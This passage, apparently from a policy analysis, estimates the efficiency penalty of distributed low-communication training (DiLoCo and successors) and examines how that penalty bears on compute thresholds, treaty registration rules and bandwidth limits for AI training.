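| A N^α M^β | 0.44% | Each doubling raises the loss by the same percentage | Constant |
| A N^α M^β + E | 0.35% | Each doubling raises the distance to the floor by the same percentage | Constant |
| A N^(α+βM) + E | 0.25% | Each added copy weakens the benefit of a larger model | Rises |
| A N^α + B M^β + E | 0.43% | Adds the same amount to the loss at every model size | Rises |

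The last column follows from the algebra. Under the second formula, for instance, a model trained with M copies has the same loss as a one-copy model that is smaller by a factor that doesn't depend on model size. The compute penalty can't shrink as models grow under any of the formulas, although the percentage gap can shrink under the second.

The errors are too similar to show which formula is right. They are also about as large as the four-copy gap of 0.26%, and they are probably too low, because Charles and colleagues started each fit from 256 random points and kept the constants that best matched the 2.4-billion-parameter losses, which were meant to test the fits. The researchers leave finding a better formula, preferably one with a theoretical explanation, as an open problem.

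The formulas give similar losses for one to eight copies but diverge quickly beyond that. The third, which had the smallest error on the test data, puts M in an exponent, α + βM. Without the floor, and with β set from the one-copy and eight-copy losses at 2.4 billion parameters, this exponent reaches zero at about 1,000 copies, where a larger model would be no better than a small one. The predicted loss there is about 18, whereas a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4. The formula therefore can't be used to predict losses for thousands of sites.

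### Runs with up to 128 copies

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes the most extensive test of large numbers of copies so far. The test covers ordinary DiLoCo with 1 to 128 copies of a 178-million-parameter model and up to 64 copies of a 512-million-parameter one. All runs of a given model used the same number of tokens, and every run merged its copies every 30 steps. The table compares the smaller model's measured losses with two of the formulas, without a floor, both set to match the losses for one copy (2.869) and eight copies (2.950).

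| Copies | Power law in M | Measured loss | M in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.98 | 3.005 | 3.05 |
| 32 | 3.01 | 3.077 | 3.25 |
| 64 | 3.03 | 3.195 | 3.69 |
| 128 | 3.06 | 3.355 | 4.75 |

The power law is too optimistic, and the other formula is far too pessimistic. At 128 copies, the measured loss had risen about two and a half times as much as the power law predicts.

The larger model's penalty can be estimated with hardly any curve-fitting. With 64 copies, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.863, only slightly better than the 2.869 that the 178-million-parameter model reached with one copy and 8.3 times less compute. The larger model therefore got almost no benefit from its extra compute, which puts the penalty at about 8. With eight copies, the same model's penalty is about 1.5, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Under the power law, the penalty at 64 copies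 should then be about 2.3. The measured penalty at 64 copies is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for 10,000 copies.

Larger models would probably come closer to matching data-parallel training, but how much closer is uncertain. From the smaller model to the larger one, the gap fell by a third with eight copies but by only a fifth with 64.

The setup also put large numbers of copies at a disadvantage, because all the copies shared one global batch. With 128 copies of the smaller model, each copy processed about 4,000 tokens per step, or two passages of text. With 10,000 copies, each would have processed about 50 tokens. A real run with that many sites would use a much larger global batch. The formula from Charles and colleagues, in which the best global batch grows as M^0.34, implies a batch 23 times larger for 10,000 copies than for one, but each copy's share would still be more than 400 times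 smaller than the batch for a single copy. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, divided among 10,000 sites, would give each site about 6,300 tokens.

The loss depends on M, the number of copies of the model, rather than the number of machines or owners. If 10,000 machines formed 100 groups, each with fast enough links to run the data-parallel method internally, M would be 100. Another approach is to split the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Epoch AI describes how the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, compressing the intermediate results to as little as a hundredth of their size. Any loss from that compression has a different cause, so a formula in M does not predict it.

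### Merging less often

A longer interval between merges, H, also raises the loss. Because the loss rose more slowly with H for larger models, Charles and colleagues suggest that large models could merge quite infrequently. They re-tuned the outer learning rate for each interval and found that the best rate rose with H. They had not expected this, since copies that drift further apart would seem to need a lower rate. A developer who lengthens the interval without re-tuning the outer learning rate would therefore probably get a higher loss than necessary.

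The best published numbers on the interval come from the 178-million-parameter model with eight copies. The table gives the compute needed relative to H = 30, using the plain power law.

| Steps between merges | DiLoCo loss | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.950 | 1 |
| 60 | 2.957 | 1.05 |
| 120 | 2.976 | 1.20 |
| 240 | 3.008 | 1.51 |

Quadrupling the interval from 60 to 240 steps reduces effective compute by a factor of about 1.4. In the OpenDiLoCo runs with 1.1 billion parameters, going from 125 to 500 steps also reduced it by a factor of about 1.4, so it is not obvious from those runs that larger models lose less. But the comparison is loose, because those runs had four copies and started from a longer interval.

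Larger models also need longer intervals between exchanges. In a footnote, Epoch AI considers a model n times larger, with a token budget that grows with it and enough extra chips to finish training in the same time. Each exchange then takes n times longer on the same links, while the computing time for a given number of steps falls by a factor of n^0.7. The interval H therefore has to grow as n^1.7 to keep utilisation the same.

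Between merges, INTELLECT-1's sites computed for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, and then communicated for 7 minutes. A model ten times larger would need about 70 minutes for each exchange, but 100 steps would take under 8 minutes. The sites would have to train for about 5,000 steps between merges to match INTELLECT-1's utilisation. The penalty at a fixed interval may fall with model size, but the longest interval that Charles and colleagues tested was 300 steps.

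Compression can shorten the exchange. Epoch AI estimates that sending 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of the entries would let INTELLECT-1's method train a model 8 times larger, with about 64 times the compute. The exchange would still take 7 minutes, but the reasoning in Epoch AI's footnote implies that computing time between merges would shrink to about 9 minutes. Utilisation would drop from 84% to about 56%, unless the sites merged every 430 steps instead of every 100. Faster links avoid the problem, so it mainly affects volunteers on ordinary connections rather than companies training across their own data centres.

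### Methods whose advantage changes with scale

Newer methods degrade less than ordinary DiLoCo as copies are added. IsoLoCo changes only the merge. It splits the averaged update for each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength before applying momentum. Most of the benefit comes from weakening a few dominant directions. At 178 million parameters, reducing only the strongest directions to the average gave a loss of 2.894, compared with 2.889 for the full method and 2.950 for DiLoCo.

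IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo grows with the number of copies. Under the plain power law, DiLoCo needs about 1.2 times as much compute as IsoLoCo to reach the same loss with one copy, 1.6 times as much with eight and 3.5 times as much with 128. For the 512-million-parameter model with 64 copies, the penalty is about 3 for IsoLoCo and about 8 for DiLoCo, each measured against its own one-copy run. The penalty at high numbers of copies therefore depends partly on the training method, and it could fall further.

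The advantage is less certain for larger models and longer merge intervals. With eight copies, IsoLoCo's loss was 2.1% lower than DiLoCo's at 178 million parameters, 2.4% lower at 512 million and 1.2% lower at 1 billion. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* attributes the smaller gain at 1 billion partly to DiLoCo improving with size, which leaves less to recover, and predicts smaller relative gains in larger models. Three sizes are too few to establish that. The advantage also shrinks as merges become rarer, from 2.1% at H = 30 to 0.6% at H = 240. Volunteers on slow links have the greatest need for long intervals, so they would gain the least from IsoLoCo.

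Muon offers a similar benefit through the training steps between merges. Thérien and colleagues compared the merged update from several copies with the update a single copy would have made on the same total batch. The two updates pointed in more similar directions with Muon than with AdamW, and the agreement fell more slowly as they added copies. They attribute this to Muon's steps all being about equally large, while AdamW's vary widely from copy to copy, so a few steps can dominate the average.

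With one or two copies, DiLoCo improved more over its data-parallel baseline than MuLoCo did over its own baseline. With more than two, MuLoCo fell short of its baseline by less than DiLoCo did, and with sixteen copies MuLoCo's results relative to its baseline improved as models grew. At 178 million parameters, combining Muon with IsoLoCo gave the lowest loss of any method with 32 or more copies, and its lead over MuLoCo grew from 0.13% at 32 copies to 1.63% at 128.

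## Applying the multiplier to compute limits

Laws on training compute do not use an effective-compute multiplier. The European and Californian thresholds apply to the number of operations a developer performs, so a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP counts the same whether it uses one site or forty. The multiplier matters more for proposals that limit the size of a single site or the speed of the links between sites. Those limits fail if compliant sites together have enough effective compute to train a model that regulators wanted to prevent.

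### Operations performed and effective compute

Suppose eight sites train one model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP between them. The table shows the effective compute at three possible multipliers.

| Multiplier | Compute penalty | Operations performed | Effective compute | Effective compute above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
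| 0.15 | 6.7 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | No |

The run is legally above the European threshold in all three cases, but its effective compute exceeds that threshold only if the multiplier is more than a third. At 0.15, the model would be about as good as one trained at a single site with a little more compute than DeepSeek-V3, but its developer would have the same duties as if it had used all 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at one site. The multiplier can't exceed 1 when measured against the best single-site run, so a limit on total operations is never too lenient on distributed training, though it may be stricter than necessary.

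Splitting training across sites does not lower the compute count. In the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer creates a model by averaging several sets of weights, the compute used to produce every set counts. Each of the eight sites in the example performs 3.75 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold, but the merged model's count is 3 × 10²⁵.

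The Commission accepts two ways of estimating the operation count. One is the 6ND formula. The other multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation, which excludes time that chips spend waiting for data. All operations count equally, however many bits each number has, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute also advises developers to count them this way. The Commission allows an error of 30% in the estimate, which is about as large as the whole penalty for eight copies in the sweep by Charles and colleagues. A legal adjustment for a penalty of that size would therefore fall within the allowed measurement error.

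Raw compute counts already ignore other kinds of inefficiency. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than twice the compute of INTELLECT-1, but under the published Chinchilla constants the small model has a worse predicted loss (2.18) than a model with INTELLECT-1's size and token budget (2.03).

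Regulators have good reasons to accept the crudeness of raw compute counts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, notes that developers can estimate training compute before a run starts and that outsiders can check it without seeing proprietary details. Neither is true of a multiplier, because it requires a single-site baseline, and nobody trains a second model of 10²⁵ FLOP just to supply one. The choice of baseline also matters. The first DiLoCo experiment gave a multiplier of 1.9 or 0.65 depending on the baseline, and a developer who wanted a lower count would have an incentive to pick the one that gave the lower figure.

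A multiplier could still matter indirectly under European law. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", but the provider can argue against the classification, and the Commission can accept or reject those arguments. A provider whose distributed run had gone badly could cite its low multiplier as evidence, though benchmark results would probably be more persuasive.

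### Two meanings of "effective compute"

In policy writing, "effective compute" often refers to algorithmic progress, not slow links. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses it alongside whether thresholds should move as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold corresponds to increasingly capable models as algorithms improve, so a regulator who wanted to keep catching models of the same ability would have to lower it.

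The distributed-training penalty works in the opposite direction, making a model weaker than one trained at a single site with the same number of operations. Algorithmic progress can offset this penalty. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a developer using distributed training with a multiplier of 0.15 could match today's best single-site run of the same size after about 21 months. Anyone who quotes an effective-compute figure should state which adjustments it includes.

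Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly because the current one covers too many older models for regulators to assess. They see the threshold as a way to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For that purpose, a distributed run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a multiplier of 0.15 is a false alarm that takes up some of the regulator's evaluation time.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which would require registration of any group of chips with "aggregate effective computing capacity" above that of 16 H100 chips, set at 15,840 trillion operations per second. This third phrase sounds like the other two but means a processing speed, which is the same whatever model the chips train. The draft counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, if the links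 between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one task. Judging whether 16 is the right number requires estimating how good a model many such groups could train together, and the multiplier is part of that estimate.

### The penalty as a delay

A compute penalty is easier to picture as time. If the compute of the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, a penalty p sets a developer back by

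delay in months = 12 × ln(p) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's online dashboard *Trends in AI* gives g = 5 for leading language models since 2020. With this value, Epoch AI's penalty of 1.5 for eight sites equals a delay of about three months, and its rough estimate of 6 for 10,000 sites equals about thirteen months. The example's multipliers of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15 correspond to delays of about two, seven and fourteen months.

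The delay depends on the growth rate as much as on the penalty.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Delay for a 1.5x penalty | Delay for a 6x penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, central estimate | 5 | 3.0 months | 13 months |
| Compute, low end of the range | 4 | 3.5 months | 16 months |
| Compute, high end of the range | 6 | 2.7 months | 12 months |
| Compute, if runs stop getting longer | 3.6 | 3.8 months | 17 months |
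| Compute and algorithms together | 15 | 1.8 months | 8 months |
| Compute under a strict treaty | 1.09 | 4.6 years | 20 years |

The low and high rows use the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth. The fourth row reflects a possible slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4x a year, but runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers could reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall to about 3.6x a year unless developers bought chips faster.

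The fifth row gives the lag in model quality. A distributed run with a 1.5x penalty has the effective compute that the largest single-site runs had three months earlier, but those earlier runs used worse algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Rahman uses, the distributed model is as good as the best single-site model from less than two months earlier.

The last row uses Rahman's assumptions for a treaty like the one proposed by Scher and colleagues, under which chips improve by 6% a year and spending grows by 3% a year. At those rates, growth would take more than four years to make up a 1.5x penalty. Including software progress of 50% a year, which Rahman expects to continue despite the treaty, shortens this to about ten months. A multiplier that causes a negligible delay today can therefore cause a serious one under a regime that slows other sources of growth.

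All these delays assume that the distributed group has as many chips as the leading single-site developer. They differ from the extra running time on a fixed set of chips, where a 1.5x penalty turns a 100-day run into a 150-day one and a 6x penalty turns it into a 600-day one. The leading developers keep advancing during that time.

### Rahman's accounting

Most estimates of the penalty give a single number. Rahman instead builds it up from separate causes, which makes it easier to see where the uncertainty lies. The calculation starts from the operations performed, 6ND, and applies two corrections:

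1. Local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η, where η ("eta") is the efficiency lost by training across sites.
2. Quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ ("chi"), where χ corrects for a model of the wrong size.

The first correction is the product of three factors, η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep, which account for the interval between merges, the compression of updates and the number of model copies. A fourth factor applies when several sites share one copy of the model and send each other compressed intermediate results.

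The interval factor is 1 − α log₁₀(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so merging every 50 steps (H = 50) gives 1 − 0.05 × 1.7 ≈ 0.91. Rahman sets the compression factor to 0.99. The copies factor is the largest cause of loss in most of the modelled runs, ranging from 0.15 to 0.90. If the other two factors are 0.91 and 0.99, the product ranges from 0.14 to 0.81. The 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example would then have an effective compute between 4 × 10²⁴ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending only on the copies factor.

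The second correction, χ, accounts for the effective compute lost when sites with little memory train a small model on too many tokens. The two corrections tend to be low together, because Rahman's copies factor also falls as the model gets smaller. Rahman considers χ too harsh for moderate overtraining, since developers often deliberately train small models for longer to save compute at inference.

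In one modelled run, with η = 0.37 and χ = 0.625, the developer would have performed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations for a local-equivalent compute of 10²⁵ FLOP and a quality-adjusted compute of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman compares legal thresholds with local-equivalent compute, but European law would apply to the operations performed, so the run would have passed the European threshold when it was a little over a third complete.

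Rahman concludes that distributed training leaves a gap in the enforcement of compute limits, which better tracking of chips and conventional oversight could narrow.

### How far the factors can be trusted

Rahman fitted the factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The modelled runs use models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the broad finding that distributed runs can exceed the thresholds to be robust, but warns that the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP are substantially uncertain.

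In the experiments with up to 128 copies, the penalty for 64 copies of a 512-million-parameter model was more than three times what a power law based on one and eight copies predicts, probably in part because each copy's batch was very small. This was an extrapolation to only eight times as many copies, far less than the 250-fold extrapolation in Rahman's largest cases.

The interval factor has a similar weakness. On a 178-million-parameter model, going from 30 to 240 steps between merges raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.51. Rahman's formula reproduces this if α is about 0.24, so α has to fall roughly fivefold by the time the model reaches 250 billion parameters. The three successive doublings of the interval raised the compute needed by factors of 1.05, 1.14 and 1.26, whereas the formula gives 1.13, 1.14 and 1.17. The formula is therefore likely to underestimate the compute needed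 at intervals much longer than those in the experiments.

The compression factor of 0.99 is based on Covenant-72B, which Rahman describes as compressing updates about 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. That run had no matched baseline, so its scores are consistent with 0.99 but also with much lower factors. This also makes it hard to accept Rahman's claim that the run validated the model's predictions at 72 billion parameters.

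Multiplying the factors also assumes that they do not interact, and no published experiment has tested this with many copies, long intervals and heavy compression together. It is also uncertain how much of the loss comes from each cause. Rahman assigns no loss to merging after every step, but Belilovsky and colleagues found most of the loss gap already present at that setting.

Rahman's other main warning concerns the Chinchilla law, which converts loss into compute. Depending on how loss behaves at larger scales, distributed training could turn out more or less capable than the quality-adjusted figures suggest, and Rahman says the error is "not directionally conservative". The extrapolation is also longer than Rahman implies. Rahman gives the law's range as up to 280 billion parameters and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models of at most 16 billion parameters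 and 500 billion tokens, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

Some of the assumptions favour the distributed developer. Rahman assumes that every site finishes its work at the same moment and that there is always enough fresh text, although a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could need tens of trillions of unique tokens.

### Why a bandwidth limit has no single multiplier

Some proposals would limit the speed of links between groups of chips. No single multiplier corresponds to a given speed limit, because a multiplier describes one run with particular settings, and a developer who faces a slower link will change the settings.

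The example below uses invented but plausible multipliers for five merge intervals. One exchange takes as long as 50 training steps on the original link, and as long as 100 after a new limit halves the link's speed. The chips are idle during each exchange. The last two columns show how fast the run gains effective compute, which is the multiplier times the utilisation.

| Steps between merges | Multiplier | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Rate before | Rate after |
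|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 50% | 33% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 67% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 80% | 67% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 89% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 0.45 | 94% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.40 |

A developer short of time would merge every 200 steps before the bandwidth limit and every 400 after it. The multiplier would fall from 0.70 to 0.60, and the rate would fall by only 14% even though the link is half as fast. A developer with plenty of time but a cap on total operations would merge every 50 steps at either link speed, because idle chips perform no operations. That developer would wait longer but keep the multiplier at 0.80. The multiplier under the same bandwidth limit is therefore 0.60 or 0.80, depending on whether the developer is constrained by time or by total operations.

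Real developers can change much more than the interval. They can compress updates further, overlap the exchange with training, use fewer and larger sites, or choose a model of a different size. In Rahman's comparison of link speeds, η is 0.42 on the slowest link and only 0.15 on one three times as fast. A faster link cannot make training less efficient in itself. The modelled developer looks for the cheapest way to reach a target and changes method as the links slow, so η can rise or fall. Epoch AI's hypothetical run on dedicated fibre uses the data-parallel method and has a multiplier of 1. To find the effect of a bandwidth limit, an analyst has to compare the best run available under the limit with the best run available without it.

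Methods such as IsoLoCo and MuLoCo reduce the loss from training many copies without changing the links between them, so a compute limit that worked with 2023 methods may be too weak for 2026 methods.

### Which way to err

An analyst unsure of the multiplier may want to pick a cautious value, which could be high or low depending on who the estimate is for.

A regulator who wants to know whether many small sites could train a dangerous model together should assume a high multiplier, because too low a figure would make a limit on site size look safer than it is. The safest assumption is a multiplier of 1, meaning no loss, which also requires no measurement.

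The low end of the multiplier range is the cautious choice for a government or company that plans to pool scattered chips because it can't build a large data centre. If it assumes a penalty of 1.25 and the actual penalty is 2.5, it will need twice the chips or twice the time it expected, and it may also run out of fresh text.

The low end of the multiplier range is also the cautious choice for an inspector who estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a check on what developers report. This method gives effective compute, so the inspector would have to divide by the multiplier to get the operations that the law counts. At a multiplier of 0.4, a distributed run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would look like a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who assumed a multiplier of 0.8 would estimate 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the real total.

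Whether a low multiplier is conservative therefore also depends on its use. Rahman writes that the model's extrapolations are typically pessimistic because they assume distributed training gets worse beyond the tested range. This pessimism strengthens Rahman's claim that distributed runs can exceed the thresholds, since the runs would exceed them even with poor efficiency. The same low multipliers would be optimistic if used to decide how large an unregistered site may safely be.

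Applying a range of penalties to the decision at hand is better than choosing one cautious number. For eight sites at 10²⁶ FLOP, the assumptions in the previous section gave penalties from 1.0 to 3.8. If that range also held for the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, its effective compute would lie between 8 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range includes the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the current evidence doesn't show whether such a model would be better or worse than a single-site model trained at the threshold.

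### How much the penalty matters

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute but do not reduce the amount they need. Large companies will probably stay ahead, because they have more chips and can adopt any useful technique that smaller groups invent. They therefore argue that export controls on chips remain useful even if training no longer requires one big site. They are more worried about oversight, since a developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that no single provider sees its full size.

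Kryś and colleagues do not estimate a multiplier. Models trained over the internet have scored worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, but the researchers hesitate to treat this as evidence of a limit, since the early projects were mostly meant to show that such training was possible. That caution seems right, because data and tuning can also lower a score.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, cites the results of Charles and colleagues as evidence that distributed training can match or exceed training at a single site, and says this would have large consequences for AI policy if it holds at larger scale. The sweep supports this for one or two copies, but shows a clear penalty with eight copies at every model size. The qualification about scale also matters, because the tests stop almost a thousandfold below the European threshold.

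Others think the penalty is large. Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* concedes that the loss of efficiency is hard to quantify but infers from companies' enthusiasm for giant data centres that it must be substantial. This is weak evidence, because companies would have reasons to prefer one large campus even if the multiplier were exactly 1. Epoch AI's list of these reasons includes simpler engineering, fewer points of failure and the freedom to use methods that need constant communication.

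Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, researchers quoted in the same article, consider the penalty irrelevant. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a leading model, even across several locations, so a government can watch those companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes the opposite view to Mueller, that AI compute is simply distributed computing and governing it would take unrealistic control over computing in general. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position and says that the largest runs could become less visible within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Both sides disagree mainly about who owns chips and whether governments can find them, so a better estimate of the multiplier would do little to resolve their disagreement.

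The penalty matters most to a group whose total compute is already near the level in question, and most projects that train over the internet are not near it. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading single-site runs, but that their compute was growing about 20x a year, compared with 5x for the leading runs. If both trends held, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. A constant 6x penalty would add about 15 months, and a 1.5x penalty would add less than four. Epoch AI doubts that the fast growth can last that long. It calls the penalty "not trivial" but says that longer runs or more chips can make up for it.

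A very large volunteer network would come closer. Epoch AI calculates that one with the peak speed of Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the European threshold. At a penalty of 6, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained at a single site with 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's raw speed does not carry over directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of work, so even the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations is probably too high.

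Pretraining is also a shrinking share of the compute that the thresholds count. European law includes fine-tuning and some of the compute used to generate synthetic data, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute after pretraining. Much of this later work is generating and scoring the model's own answers, which requires less communication between sites, and both Kryś and colleagues and the Transformer article predict that it will suit distributed training better. A multiplier measured in pretraining therefore should not be applied to all of such a run's compute. If a developer pretrains with a multiplier of 0.4 and does the rest of the training without any loss, the run's effective compute is probably higher than 40% of the count, but nobody has measured how much of the loss from pretraining carries over into the later stages.
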